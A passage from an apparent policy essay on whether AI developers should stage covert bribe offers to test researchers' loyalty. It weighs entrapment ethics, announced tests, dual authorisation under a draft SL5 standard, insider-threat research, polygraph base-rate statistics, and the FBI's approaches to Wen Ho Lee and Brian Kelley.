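Researchers have to share ideas that may be wrong, admit that experiments have failed, and sometimes tell a more senior colleague that a favourite theory doesn't work. They are less likely to do any of this with someone whose motives they doubt. Pfeffer cites a survey of 1,202 American adults in which 23% said they would offer more ideas and solutions if they trusted their leaders, although people's predictions about their own behaviour are not very reliable. Ethical Systems cites studies that link surveillance to poorer problem-solving, less creativity and lower psychological safety.

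Good research can also look like spying, because it can involve asking about other teams' work. A researcher whose training run keeps failing may badly need to know how another team fixed the same problem, and the best researchers are often curious about projects they have no part in. If staff believe that asking such questions attracts fake recruiters, they may ask fewer of them.

Managers would find it hard to measure how much help they lose when researchers resent being deceived, because nobody can count the suggestions a researcher decides not to make. Much of a laboratory's success depends on this voluntary help, and so does the chance that managers hear about a dangerous result early.

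Defenders of covert testing can reply that the leading AI developers are hardly open institutions and already bar some staff from some buildings. Weapons laboratories have produced a great deal of good science under much stricter security. A company could also limit the damage by using only outsiders as testers and having them ask for model weights rather than ideas. That would protect conversations between colleagues better than conversations at conferences, where researchers also learn. In principle, a company could measure the damage by comparing similar teams before and after a programme began, but it would have to tell at least some of them about the tests.

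### Creating a temptation

Even someone who expected covert tests to work perfectly might think they are wrong. A company that tests one researcher partly to frighten the others is using that researcher as a tool. It is also creating a temptation, and may ruin a person who would otherwise have had an uneventful career.

In *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing* (2022), the philosophers Hill, McLeod and Tanyi distinguish virtue testing from intentional temptation and entrapment. A virtue test gives someone an opportunity to do wrong, such as money left on a desk, to find out whether they would take it. In intentional temptation, the tester also tries to make the person want to take the money. In entrapment, the tester gets the person to do wrong by asking for it, recommending it or offering a bribe, with the aim of exposing them afterwards. By these definitions, planting a confidential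 document where a researcher will find it may be only a virtue test, but offering the researcher $500,000 for a copy of a model's weights is attempted entrapment.

A common objection to entrapment is that the person entrapped may not deserve blame. Paul Hughes, another philosopher, argues that temptation sets a person's will against itself and so undermines the autonomy that blame requires. Hill and colleagues are not convinced, because people can resist many temptations, and someone whose autonomy is only partly compromised is still partly to blame. Their reply seems right for the imaginary researcher, who had weeks to think about the consultant's offer.

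Hill and colleagues also reject the principle that nobody may ever intend another person to do wrong. They use the case of John Francis, who shot at Queen Victoria in 1842 after a failed attempt the day before. Suppose Prince Albert had spotted Francis loading the pistol and waited for him to point it, so as to catch him in the act. Albert would have intended Francis to do something wrong, but they think he would have been justified.

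Their own objection is that a person who asks for a wrongful act becomes morally allied with it. They compare this to the difference between lying to someone and merely misleading them. A researcher caught by a fake consultant can protest, with some justification, that the company asked for the weights. The objection applies even when the target refuses, so it covers the 499 loyal employees as well as the one who fails.

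They think such tests are worse if the tester believes the target would not otherwise do wrong, or if the tester does not intend to prevent later wrongdoing. A developer that tests everyone with access does intend to prevent thefts, but it also believes that nearly all of these people are loyal, so the first objection applies to almost every test. It applied much less to the FBI, which already suspected Nozette and Mascheroni.

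They think high enough stakes can outweigh these concerns. They imagine a police chief who leaves money around headquarters to prove that the force is honest and so prevent serious unrest. The theft of a dangerous AI model might be just as serious. But the chief only leaves money lying about, whereas a real recruiter asks for secrets and offers to pay, so a company has more to justify the more closely it imitates one.

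In *Lying* (1978), a standard work on the ethics of deception, Sissela Bok observed that liars tend to overrate the good their lies do and underrate the harm. She proposed that they ask whether they could publicly defend a deceptive practice to reasonable people, including those it might deceive. A company can do this without revealing the details of any test, by giving staff general notice and listening to their response. In *Secrets* (1982), Bok also warned that secrecy shuts out criticism and so weakens the judgement of those who rely on it. A security chief who is afraid to ask staff whether they approve of covert tests should perhaps be less confident that they would.

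Consent makes covert testing easier to justify, but it is not enough on its own. Hill and colleagues accept that police officers may give up their right not to be entrapped when they take the job, and cite other writers who justify testing officers by the constant danger of corruption in policing. AI research has no comparable record of corruption, so the argument for testing researchers must rest on how much harm a single theft could do. Even with consent, Hill and colleagues would keep entrapment as a last resort. Employment and privacy law may also limit what a contract can permit.

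Two people could agree on every estimate of risk, including how much harm a theft would do, and still disagree about how much deception that harm would justify, because that is a question of values, not fact. In Charles Sturt University's *Without trust comes surveillance*, the philosopher John Weckert warned that security measures can destroy trust, but accepted that people may sometimes think the measures more important than trust.

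They might also disagree about what a company owes staff who fail the test. Suppose ten of its 500 researchers would give in to a patient and generous recruiter, and foreign intelligence services approach 1% of the staff each year. Each researcher then has roughly a 10% chance of a real approach over a decade. Testing everyone might expose all ten, but about nine of them would never have received a real offer in that time.

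A defender can fairly say that all ten were security weaknesses, and that nobody could have known which of them a spy would find. The company could also move them to less sensitive work instead of dismissing them or calling the police. But it would still have to explain the move to them, and any honest explanation would include that they had agreed to sell the weights to a colleague.

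## The case for announced tests and for relying less on loyalty

A company that expects foreign states to try to bribe its researchers could still refuse to test them in secret. It might tell staff about the tests and restrict what the testers can do. It might also rely less on loyalty by organising its work so that one disloyal employee can do less damage.

### Four designs

A company could tell staff nothing about its loyalty tests, or it could give general notice that tests may happen. It could also test only volunteers who agree to face a test at some point in, say, the next two years. Or it could test its defences rather than individual employees.

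| Design | Realism | Deterrence | Fairness | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully covert tests | Highest, until staff discover the programme | None while the programme stays secret | Lowest, because nobody has agreed to it or can object | How an unsuspecting employee reacted to one approach |
| General notice, unannounced tests | High, if tests are rare and resemble real approaches | Strongest, because any offer might be fake | Better, though staff may be unable to refuse | How staff react when they know that tests exist |
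| Volunteer pool | Fairly high, especially long after people sign up | Covers volunteers only | Best of the three kinds of test, if refusing costs nothing | How volunteers react, which probably flatters the company |
| No tests of individuals | Can be high for exercises against systems | Comes from monitoring and access controls | Nobody faces a staged bribe | Whether a rogue employee could steal the weights, but not whether anyone would |

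General notice that tests may happen need not make them much less realistic, because a warning in January does little to help a researcher recognise a fake consultant in September, especially if the company stages few tests. Notice also lets staff object before anyone deceives them, though they cannot do so freely if they would lose their jobs for objecting. It may not protect trust as well as its supporters hope, and there is some experimental evidence on this question.

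Volunteers have consented more fully, but anyone planning to steal would probably not volunteer, and neither would many honest people who dislike deception. If the company treated refusal as suspicious, joining would no longer be voluntary. Testing only volunteers also does little to deter everyone else, because employees who have refused to join know that any offer they receive is not from the company, which leaves only the risk that it comes from the FBI.

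A pool of volunteers is more useful for measuring how staff respond than for ruling out a thief. If testers approach 60 volunteers and 42 of them tell the security team, the company can estimate that about 70% of similar people would report an approach, give or take 12 percentage points. If none of the 60 takes the money, up to about 5% of similar people might still do so, which is far too high a limit to rule out a thief among 500 employees. But if only a third of volunteers report an approach, even after agreeing to a test, the company learns that its reporting system works badly and can fix it without knowing who kept quiet.

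A company that tests no individuals can still run realistic exercises, such as the tests with insider credentials that Nevo proposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures for protecting research ideas include random spot checks of how staff keep their workspaces, use their devices and handle sensitive documents. An employee might fail by leaving a notebook on a desk. The company would use the results to plan training and improve its rules.

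### Safeguards for staff

A company that tests individuals still needs someone to lie to them. Several safeguards could limit the harm, but most of them also reduce what the company learns.

Debriefing means telling an employee afterwards that the approach was fake, why the company staged it and what the tester recorded. Psychologists do much the same after experiments that involve deception. The company should debrief people who passed as well as those who failed, and do it quickly, because someone who thinks a foreign intelligence service has found them may be frightened for their family. A fully covert programme could hardly debrief anyone, since the first few people to hear the truth would probably tell their colleagues. Telling all staff in advance that tests take place removes that problem, although the testers would need a new script once employees had discussed the old one.

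A rule against dismissing anyone for a single failure would protect a researcher who was misleading the consultant, or who meant to report the call and forgot. The company could respond with a conversation or training instead. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article for people who run insider-risk programmes, recommends that investigators consider evidence against their suspicions as well as for them. It also suggests pairing penalties with confidential grievance procedures, and an employee who says the tester misunderstood would need both protections.

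The rule is harder to defend when someone agrees to sell the weights. A company that left that person's access unchanged would look reckless if a theft followed. It could suspend their access while it investigated, or avoid the problem by ending every test before the tester asks for anything secret. An employee who takes $1,000 for an hour's general conversation and then fails to report an odder second call probably needs advice. The company would learn nothing about how staff respond to a large bribe, but it would avoid most of what Hill and colleagues object to in entrapment, because the tester would never ask the employee to do anything seriously wrong.

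If the company reports results only in aggregate, managers learn what share of staff reported an approach but not who did. In a team of four, a single failure would nearly identify the person, so the company would have to combine teams until each group was large enough to hide individuals. It would also give up catching anyone through the tests. Before testing began, it would need to decide what to do if an employee goes beyond talking and tries to copy the weights. Ordinary monitoring should catch that attempt, and the company could act on the logs without using the test.

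Somebody must still know the names of those tested, so an operator outside line management, such as an independent firm that answers to the board, could choose employees by lot and keep the records. Otherwise, a manager could use a fake recruiter to target a troublesome researcher, or let a failed test influence a promotion decision. The intelligence agencies that Nevo would put in charge of security exercises are also outside line management, but employees might reasonably fear that an agency would keep their names for its own purposes.

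Finally, testers should never pose as journalists, regulators, auditors, safety organisations or the staff of a reporting hotline, because an employee who has met a fake one may not trust a real one when there is danger to report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put protection for staff who report security concerns at the second of their five levels, among measures they consider good value for any organisation with valuable AI research. A company that faked its own hotline would undermine one of its basic defences. The ban has a drawback, since real spies can pose as journalists and will have more reason to if they learn that testers never do. A company could warn staff about this risk and give them a way to check a caller's identity.

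### Requiring two people to act

All these arrangements test what an employee would do if offered a bribe. This matters less if no employee can deliver the weights alone. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer might achieve this. They published the first draft in March 2026 for a non-profit task force, and acknowledged help from security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic but did not claim their endorsement. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

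The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. At every level, employees complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the lowest two levels, they also sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring. At SenL-3 they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at SenL-4 they must give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for custodians of the model weights, who accept some restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

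Staff would know about these obligations before they signed. The draft's personnel provisions include no staged approaches, but they leave the details of vetting and monitoring to a companion document.

Dual authorisation means two people must approve an operation. Under the draft, each company decides which operations require it, with emphasis on those involving the most capable models or the keys that encrypt them. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. A company can enforce the rule cryptographically by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the secure areas where staff can reach protected systems.

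Suppose a foreign state would pay up to $1 billion for a set of weights. If one administrator can copy them alone, that administrator's help is worth up to $1 billion to the state. If a second person has to approve the copy, and the state has only a 10% chance of corrupting that person, the first administrator's help is worth at most $100 million. That would still cover a very large bribe, but the recruiter also has to approach two people, either of whom may report the attempt, and may pay the first before knowing whether the second will agree. An administrator who is threatened can also truthfully say that they cannot copy the weights alone.

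The effect is large in the example from Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, in which a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. The chance that at least one of them would steal the weights is 64%, but the chance that at least two would is about 26%. The second figure overstates the danger, because the two would have to find each other. If the company picks the second approver at random, a thief has about a 1 in 50 chance of getting someone equally willing, and asking the wrong person could end the plot. The US government's security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues built their draft, recommend that organizations consider rotating these duties for much the same reason. But the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and two friends who both believe the company is behaving dangerously may well act together.

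Dual authorisation can also fail without a second thief, because a tired colleague may approve whatever arrives or the thief may disguise the copy as routine maintenance. The draft therefore includes limits that do not depend on an approver's judgement. Code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run on the systems that hold the weights, and a physical limit on the outgoing connection prevents anyone from sending the weights out quickly. The draft does not specify that limit, but at one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to send.

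A drawback of giving fewer people access is that recruiters get a shorter list of targets. Nevo suggested that key staff who could undermine security on their own may eventually need special protection.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubted whether companies can vet people well enough without government help, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the necessary monitoring. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told US defence, energy and intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and mentioned help with vetting. The same article, citing The Information, says officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, until the industry objected. Grading jobs seems fairer than secretly testing the people in them, but much less so if nationality decides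 who can hold the jobs.

### Ideas that employees carry in their heads

A researcher can describe a valuable idea in a 30-minute call without anyone else's approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing research so that few people know all of it. They imagine a researcher who needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of their five levels, the researcher receives only a summary of that relationship, and a log records the transfer. A recruiter who bribed the researcher would get the summary but not the recipe.

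The people who wrote the recipe still know it, but stricter compartments would limit how many other secrets they knew. At the fifth level, staff in the most sensitive compartments cannot also work in others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about whether the strictest security was worth the lost productivity. A company that kept its secrets this way could fall behind because its researchers could not help each other.

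### Giving employees reasons to stay loyal

A company therefore still depends on some researchers not wanting to sell what they know. A staged bribe can at best measure that loyalty. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied whether employers can strengthen it.

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) focused on perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Co-author Denise Rousseau's work on psychological contracts suggests why employees who feel let down might turn against an employer. The team first used public sources to rate three cases of disgruntled insiders. Perceived support was low in all three, engagement with the job was low in two, and relations with colleagues were poor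 in only one.

In August 2016 the team surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who work on insider threats, and received 23 usable replies, one per organisation. Respondents estimated how well supported their organisation's staff felt, how fairly the organisation treated them, and how often staff committed various kinds of theft and sabotage involving computers. On five-point scales, each extra point of support went with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness was shallower, at −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12).

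Neither interval includes zero, but this is weak evidence that supportive employers have fewer insiders. Each respondent estimated both support and misbehaviour, and someone who likes their employer may rate it well on both. Theft could also make staff feel less supported, if organisations respond with controls that staff resent. Or bad management could cause both low morale and theft. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they could not generalise from this sample or show causation. Their list of misbehaviour also included plagiarising a co-worker, which is very different from selling a model to a foreign state.

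The team's simulation adds little evidence. In a simulated organisation of about 1,000 people, roughly 150 are disgruntled, and 0.2% of those attack it each year, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. When the team halved the rate at which employees become disgruntled and raised the recovery rate by 50%, the number of incidents fell by about half. But the team chose plausible values for many of the inputs, including the attack rate, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on them.

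Some later work develops the practical advice. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) argues that misbehaviour may recur if an employer ignores the bad management behind it. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes a follow-up survey of the same information-sharing group, in which practitioners worried that relying too heavily on controls could undermine trust and drive away valued employees. Their concern carries some weight because they help to run such controls, but they did not measure how many employees left. The article presents supportive management as an addition to controls rather than a replacement. For example, it suggests that employers who monitor staff should also give them more say over their work.

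AI developers would have to adapt this advice. Better pay may mean little to researchers who are already rich, and some may be angry mainly because they think the company is ignoring danger. For them, support would include managers who take a worrying safety test result seriously. An employee with debts or a family crisis might be less tempted by a stranger's money if the company offered help without putting their career at risk. But support is unlikely to win over someone a foreign intelligence service has placed in the company. The company would have to rely on compartments, a second approver and a slow connection to guard against that person.

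## Whether a covert test can tell loyal from disloyal staff

A company that has divided up access to its model weights might still want to know which researchers would sell them if they could. The usefulness of a covert test depends on how often the people who fail it are disloyal and how reliably a pass indicates loyalty. There are no known results from AI developers, so the closest well-studied comparison is the polygraph, which US agencies use to screen employees for spies. A polygraph works very differently from a staged bribe, but in both cases the employer is looking for something very rare.

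### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen staff, particularly at the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories. It uses a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The examiner can fail people on slight signs of deception (the strict setting below) or only on strong ones (the lenient setting).

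| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the strict setting, about 1 in 200 people who fail are spies (8 of 1,606). On the lenient setting, about 1 in 20 are (2 of 41), but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, which is less than the 99.9% an agency would get right by testing nobody and declaring everyone loyal.

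These figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but the median in the laboratory data it examined was 0.86. The committee expected real screening to be even less accurate, because nearly all the research concerned lies about one specific incident, usually a mock crime.

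After the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, managers in the FBI's national security division proposed random polygraph tests for the bureau's own staff. Their superiors refused, largely because they worried about false positives, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the bureau, and nobody can know whether he would have failed one.

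### How a bribe differs from a polygraph reading

An honest person can fail a polygraph through nerves, because the fear of being disbelieved can produce the same bodily response as guilt. A staged bribe offer tests conduct that the tester can record, such as agreeing to copy a company's model weights for $500,000, which is hard to do by accident. The committee's figure of 1,598 loyal people failing a polygraph therefore doesn't indicate how many would fail a staged bribe offer.

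However, disloyal employees are rare, which is a problem for any test that makes mistakes. Suppose one of 500 employees with access would sell the weights, and such a person fails the test 80% of the time. How strongly a failure suggests disloyalty then depends heavily on what the company counts as a failure. The error rates below are invented.

| What counts as failing | Share of loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who fail, out of 499 | Chance that someone who fails would sell |
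|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to hand over the weights | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Continuing to talk after an odd question | 1 in 20 | 25 | 3% |
| Not reporting the approach | 3 in 10 | 150 | 0.5% |

A company that wants to avoid false accusations will count staff as disloyal only if they clearly agree to sell. But a careful seller may spend a month haggling or asking for proof of the buyer's identity, and will pass the test if the tester gives up too soon. The 80% in the first row is therefore probably too high. The company faces much the same trade-off between false accusations and missed sellers as the polygraph examiner, though a less severe one.

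A covert test could also repeat one of the agencies' mistakes. The committee saw no sign that any agency had clear and stable criteria for judging answers to its screening questions. These questions are necessarily general, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, so an honest person may be unsure of the true answer. A security team that has not decided in advance whether taking $1,000 for a chat is a failure will have similar trouble judging the results, and may be tempted to decide after seeing who took the money.

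The committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, and noted that no more accurate test existed to follow it. An AI developer, however, can follow up by checking its access logs. These might confirm that an employee who accepted a fake offer had already been copying files. But they could not clear an employee who had stolen nothing and had said yes only this once, because that person's logs would look like anyone else's.

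### When nobody fails

Staging a realistic bribe offer can take weeks, so a company would probably test only a sample of its staff. Suppose it tests 100 of its 1,000 employees, picked at random, and none of them accepts the bribe. If 3% of the workforce would have accepted, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company therefore cannot rule out a true rate of about 3%, or 30 people.

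The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests with no failures. If a share p of staff would fail, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p and falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

The true rate may well be far below the limit, and 30 potential thieves would be a startling number. But to bring the limit down to 1 in 500, the company would need about 1,500 clean results. At 100 tests a year, that would take 15 years, and by then many of the people tested first would have left and others would have acquired debts or grievances. The rule also assumes that everyone who would sell the weights would accept the test offer. If half of them would turn it down, perhaps because they suspect a trap or want something other than money, the limit doubles to 6%.

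The test is also unlikely to catch a lone seller. If the company tests 100 of its 500 employees at random, there is a one in five chance that the seller is among them. If a seller fails the test 80% of the time, the overall chance of catching them is 16%.

### The approach to Wen Ho Lee

Investigators who test only people they already suspect start from a much higher base rate of disloyalty. The FBI's stings on Nozette and Mascheroni ended in guilty pleas. In two other cases, in the late 1990s, the FBI staged approaches to men it strongly suspected of espionage but learned little about whether they were spies.

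In 1996 the FBI began investigating whether Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had given China design information about the W-88, a US nuclear warhead. The following year, Justice Department lawyers declined to seek a surveillance warrant, partly because they doubted the evidence showed that he was working for a foreign power at the time. FBI headquarters then suggested 15 further steps. The Albuquerque office took few of them, but it carried out a false-flag approach in August 1998.

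The fullest official account is in the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). An undercover agent phoned Lee, claiming to represent the "concerned Department" in Beijing, and said he wanted to make sure Lee was all right after the conviction of Peter Lee, a Chinese-American scientist in California.

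Lee was sceptical. He said that laboratory rules allowed him to meet a foreign official but required him to report it, and that he would rather talk by phone. When the caller insisted that some matters were too sensitive for the phone, Lee agreed to come to a hotel, but he rang back about ten minutes later to cancel. The caller asked if he had any material for China, and Lee said no. But the next day he accepted a pager number for future contact.

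Lee did not report the calls promptly. He told his wife, who told a friend, who told the Energy Department's security staff. When counterintelligence officers questioned him, he was vague and left out the hotel and the pager number.

Either a loyal scientist or a spy might have done all this. A loyal scientist could have been frightened by a call from a foreign official just after another scientist's conviction, and then embarrassed that he had nearly gone to the hotel. A spy could have wanted to stay in contact with Beijing while telling security as little as possible. The caller also told Lee that material and a speech he had earlier taken to China had been very helpful, and the subcommittee thought it significant that Lee did not deny having supplied any. But Lee had visited a Chinese weapons laboratory on official business in 1986 and 1988, so he may have thought the caller meant something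 innocent.

Officials disagreed about the result. The Energy Department's head of counterintelligence called the operation unsuccessful and thought it might have alerted Lee to the investigation. An FBI supervisor told the Justice Department's lawyers only that it had produced no positive result, and did not mention Lee's incomplete reporting. Senators Thompson and Lieberman (1999) concluded in *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling* that the FBI's efforts that summer did not settle whether Lee was a foreign agent, but produced information relevant to a warrant.

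The subcommittee went further, arguing that Lee's responses, added to the earlier evidence, strengthened the case for a warrant, although none of them was enough alone. It said that Randy Bellows, the federal prosecutor who reviewed the investigation for the attorney general, also thought the approach had strengthened the case and that the FBI had mishandled the result. This claim is modest, because a warrant would only have let the FBI look for evidence that the phone calls had not supplied.

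Lee had broken security rules, but the fake official's questions did not reveal this. Between 1993 and 1997 he had copied the equivalent of more than 400,000 pages, including secret weapons data, onto portable tapes. Investigators discovered this only after he let them search his office computer in March 1999. Thompson and Lieberman found that Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring of his computer. The FBI did not know about the form, and Thompson and Lieberman were unsure whether it would have permitted a search. AI developers can already inspect their own systems, which is a more direct way to find someone copying weights than having a stranger phone staff and ask for them.

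Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified data. An American Scientist (2002) review of two books about the case noted that the charges alleged an intent to injure the United States, which most people took to mean espionage. After about nine months in jail, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defence information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

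The FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2001) described the Bellows report as a case study in how not to run a counterintelligence investigation. Bellows found that officials had spent "years investigating the wrong crime" after the Energy Department mischaracterised what China had obtained. The government eventually began a new inquiry into how China had got the information. Nobody has established that Lee spied for China, so nobody can say what result an accurate test would have given. The polygraph committee had the same difficulty with field studies, which often lacked independent proof of who was lying.

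### The approach to Brian Kelley

Brian Kelley's response was much less ambiguous. He was a CIA officer who had helped uncover Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Somebody warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch in the act, and Kelley was one of the few people at the CIA who had known about the case. Hanssen had given the warning, but the FBI became convinced that it was Kelley.

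According to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, FBI agents searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and invented an investigation as an excuse to give him a polygraph, which he passed. Then a man posing as a Russian intelligence officer knocked on his door. The man said that friends were worried about Kelley and had a passport for him, and that someone would meet him at a metro station the next evening to get him out of the country. In the author Pete Earley's account, Kelley shut the door in his face. The next morning he reported the visit to a senior FBI official, not knowing that the official was leading the hunt for the spy.

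Kelley responded as an employer would want. But his lawyer, John Moustakas, said the investigators took the response as further proof of guilt, because only a brilliant spy would have recognised the ruse and exposed it. He said they had explained away the polygraph in the same way. Moustakas was not a neutral witness, and the inspector general's public summary, which refers to Kelley only as "the CIA suspect", supports the general picture but not this detail. The inspector general found that the FBI's initial choice of suspect was understandable, and that his sometimes suspicious behaviour contributed to its belief in his guilt. But the squad became so committed to that belief that it lost some of its objectivity and neglected other possibilities.

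The investigators did not have to clear Kelley just because he reported the visit. Suppose they were 90% sure he was a spy and thought an innocent officer would report such a visit 90% of the time. If they expected a spy to report it 10% of the time, his report should have cut their confidence to 50%. If they expected a spy to report it half the time, they should still have been 83% sure. An estimate of half is not absurd, because an experienced spy-catcher like Kelley might well have seen through the visitor.

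Kelley's report of the visit should have made the FBI more suspicious only if it thought spies were more likely than innocent people to report. In that case, his silence should have made it less suspicious. It is hard to believe that the FBI would have relaxed if Kelley had told nobody. An employer can guard against this by writing down before a test what each response would mean, and cancelling the test if it would treat every response as a sign of disloyalty.

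The CIA suspended Kelley in 1999, and he spent about a year and a half at home. CBS News reported that about a third of the roughly 25 investigators believed him. The case against Kelley collapsed when the FBI obtained a recording of the spy talking to his Soviet handler. Someone who was there told CBS News that some investigators argued Kelley would have been too clever to make the call himself. A colleague then recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

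The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and later cleared Kelley. It apologised five months after the arrest, under pressure from Congress, according to Kelley's obituary in The Washington Times (2011). David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the evidence had pointed to the CIA and that he would have done nothing differently.

These were counterintelligence cases involving people with security clearances, and an AI developer would not have the FBI's power to tap a suspect's home phone or offer him a false passport. Even with those powers, the FBI misread a man who had passed its tests. A company's security team would have less evidence to correct such a mistake, and could suspend someone without a prosecutor reviewing its reasoning.

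### Why a spy might pass

Real spies have good reasons to refuse a staged approach, although the investigators' theory about Kelley was wrong. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has an agreed way of contacting it. A stranger who ignores those arrangements is probably a tester, or at best an amateur from another service, and dealing with him would risk an existing income for an uncertain one.

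Hanssen would have had particular reason to distrust a visitor like the one who came to Kelley's door. He never told his Russian handlers who he was, and he communicated with them under a false name, mostly by leaving packages in hiding places. So a man claiming to come from them would have had to explain how they had found his address.

Hanssen also used reporting to his advantage. While working at FBI headquarters, he hacked into his colleagues' computers and read sensitive counterintelligence documents. He grew nervous and told his managers, pretending that he had wanted to show them a security flaw, and nobody questioned it. A spy who can gain credit by reporting his own break-in can surely gain it by reporting a bribe that someone else offers him.

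Hanssen also looked for warnings by repeatedly searching the FBI's case system for his own name and address. He found the investigation into his own spying, though the FBI then suspected Kelley. An AI researcher would not normally have access to the security team's files, but a system administrator might, and administrators are among the people a company would most want to test.

Not every insider is this careful. A newly recruited researcher might mistake the tester for a colleague of the real recruiter, or be greedy enough to sell to a second buyer. Hanssen himself was often reckless, and banked Russian money in his own name a block from FBI headquarters. Covert tests may therefore catch careless beginners more often than the experienced spies who could do the most damage. The polygraph committee similarly worried that the most serious security threats would have the motive and the resources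 to learn how to beat the machine.

### Detection, deterrence and measurement

The case for covert tests depends on whether the company wants to detect disloyal staff, deter disloyalty, or measure how its workforce behaves.

Detecting disloyal staff is the weakest of these uses. If someone plainly agrees to sell the weights, the company learns something important about that person. But it learns little from a refusal, because loyal employees, cautious spies and people waiting for a better offer are all likely to refuse. Since nearly everyone will refuse, most of a programme's evidence will be weak. The polygraph committee warned that overconfidence in screening could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. A company would be making that mistake if it gave people more access because they had refused a staged bribe.

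Deterrence is a more promising use, because a test can deter people without being accurate. The committee thought polygraph screening probably had some value as a deterrent, but attributed this to people's belief that it works. Hanssen gave some support to the idea of deterrence when he told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great. But he said detailed financial disclosure, not staged offers, would have deterred him most. Hanssen was a practised liar, though he had little obvious reason to lie about this.

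Robert Hanssen's example also weakens the case for staged offers, because he volunteered to Soviet military intelligence in 1979 and to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, in 1985. Fake recruiters make employees distrust buyers who approach them, but do much less to deter an employee who chooses the buyer, unless the security services also pose as buyers.

In 1993, Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, told him that he was an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB, and offered him a package of secrets. The officer refused it and told his superiors, and Russia protested to the US government, apparently believing that the FBI had staged the approach. Fear of a trap had probably led the Russians to turn away a real and very valuable spy. An AI developer would want its researchers to be equally suspicious of strangers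 offering money. But reporting an approach does not always expose the person who made it. The FBI investigated this one without identifying Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the bureau's own computers.

Covert tests are best suited to measuring the workforce as a whole, provided that the company measures reporting rather than willingness to sell. A modest sample is enough to estimate the reporting rate, and a second sample can show whether training has raised it. If 50 of 100 employees report a fake recruiter one year, and 70 of another 100 do so after a training course, the reporting rate has risen by 20 percentage points, give or take about 13. But to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share willing to sell, the company would have to test more than 2,000 people each time.

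The share of staff who report a test approach depends on how the approach is scripted. A company that always uses a consultant at a conference bar will not learn how its staff respond to a recruiter on a dating app. It can compare reporting rates from one year to the next only if the approaches are about equally convincing.

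## Whether secret scrutiny damages trust and conduct

A covert testing programme could accurately measure how many employees report a fake recruiter and still harm the company by making those employees less honest or less willing to help. No known experiment has compared the later conduct of staff whose employer staged bribes for them with that of colleagues who were left alone. Most of the relevant research is about monitoring, or about control, where an employer limits what people are free to do. An employee who resents being filmed might resent a fake consultant more, because the consultant lied, or less, because the consultant called only three times and then stopped. The research is therefore a fair guide to how people react when an employer seems to doubt them, but only an indirect guide to how they would react to a staged bribe.

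### The average effect of monitoring

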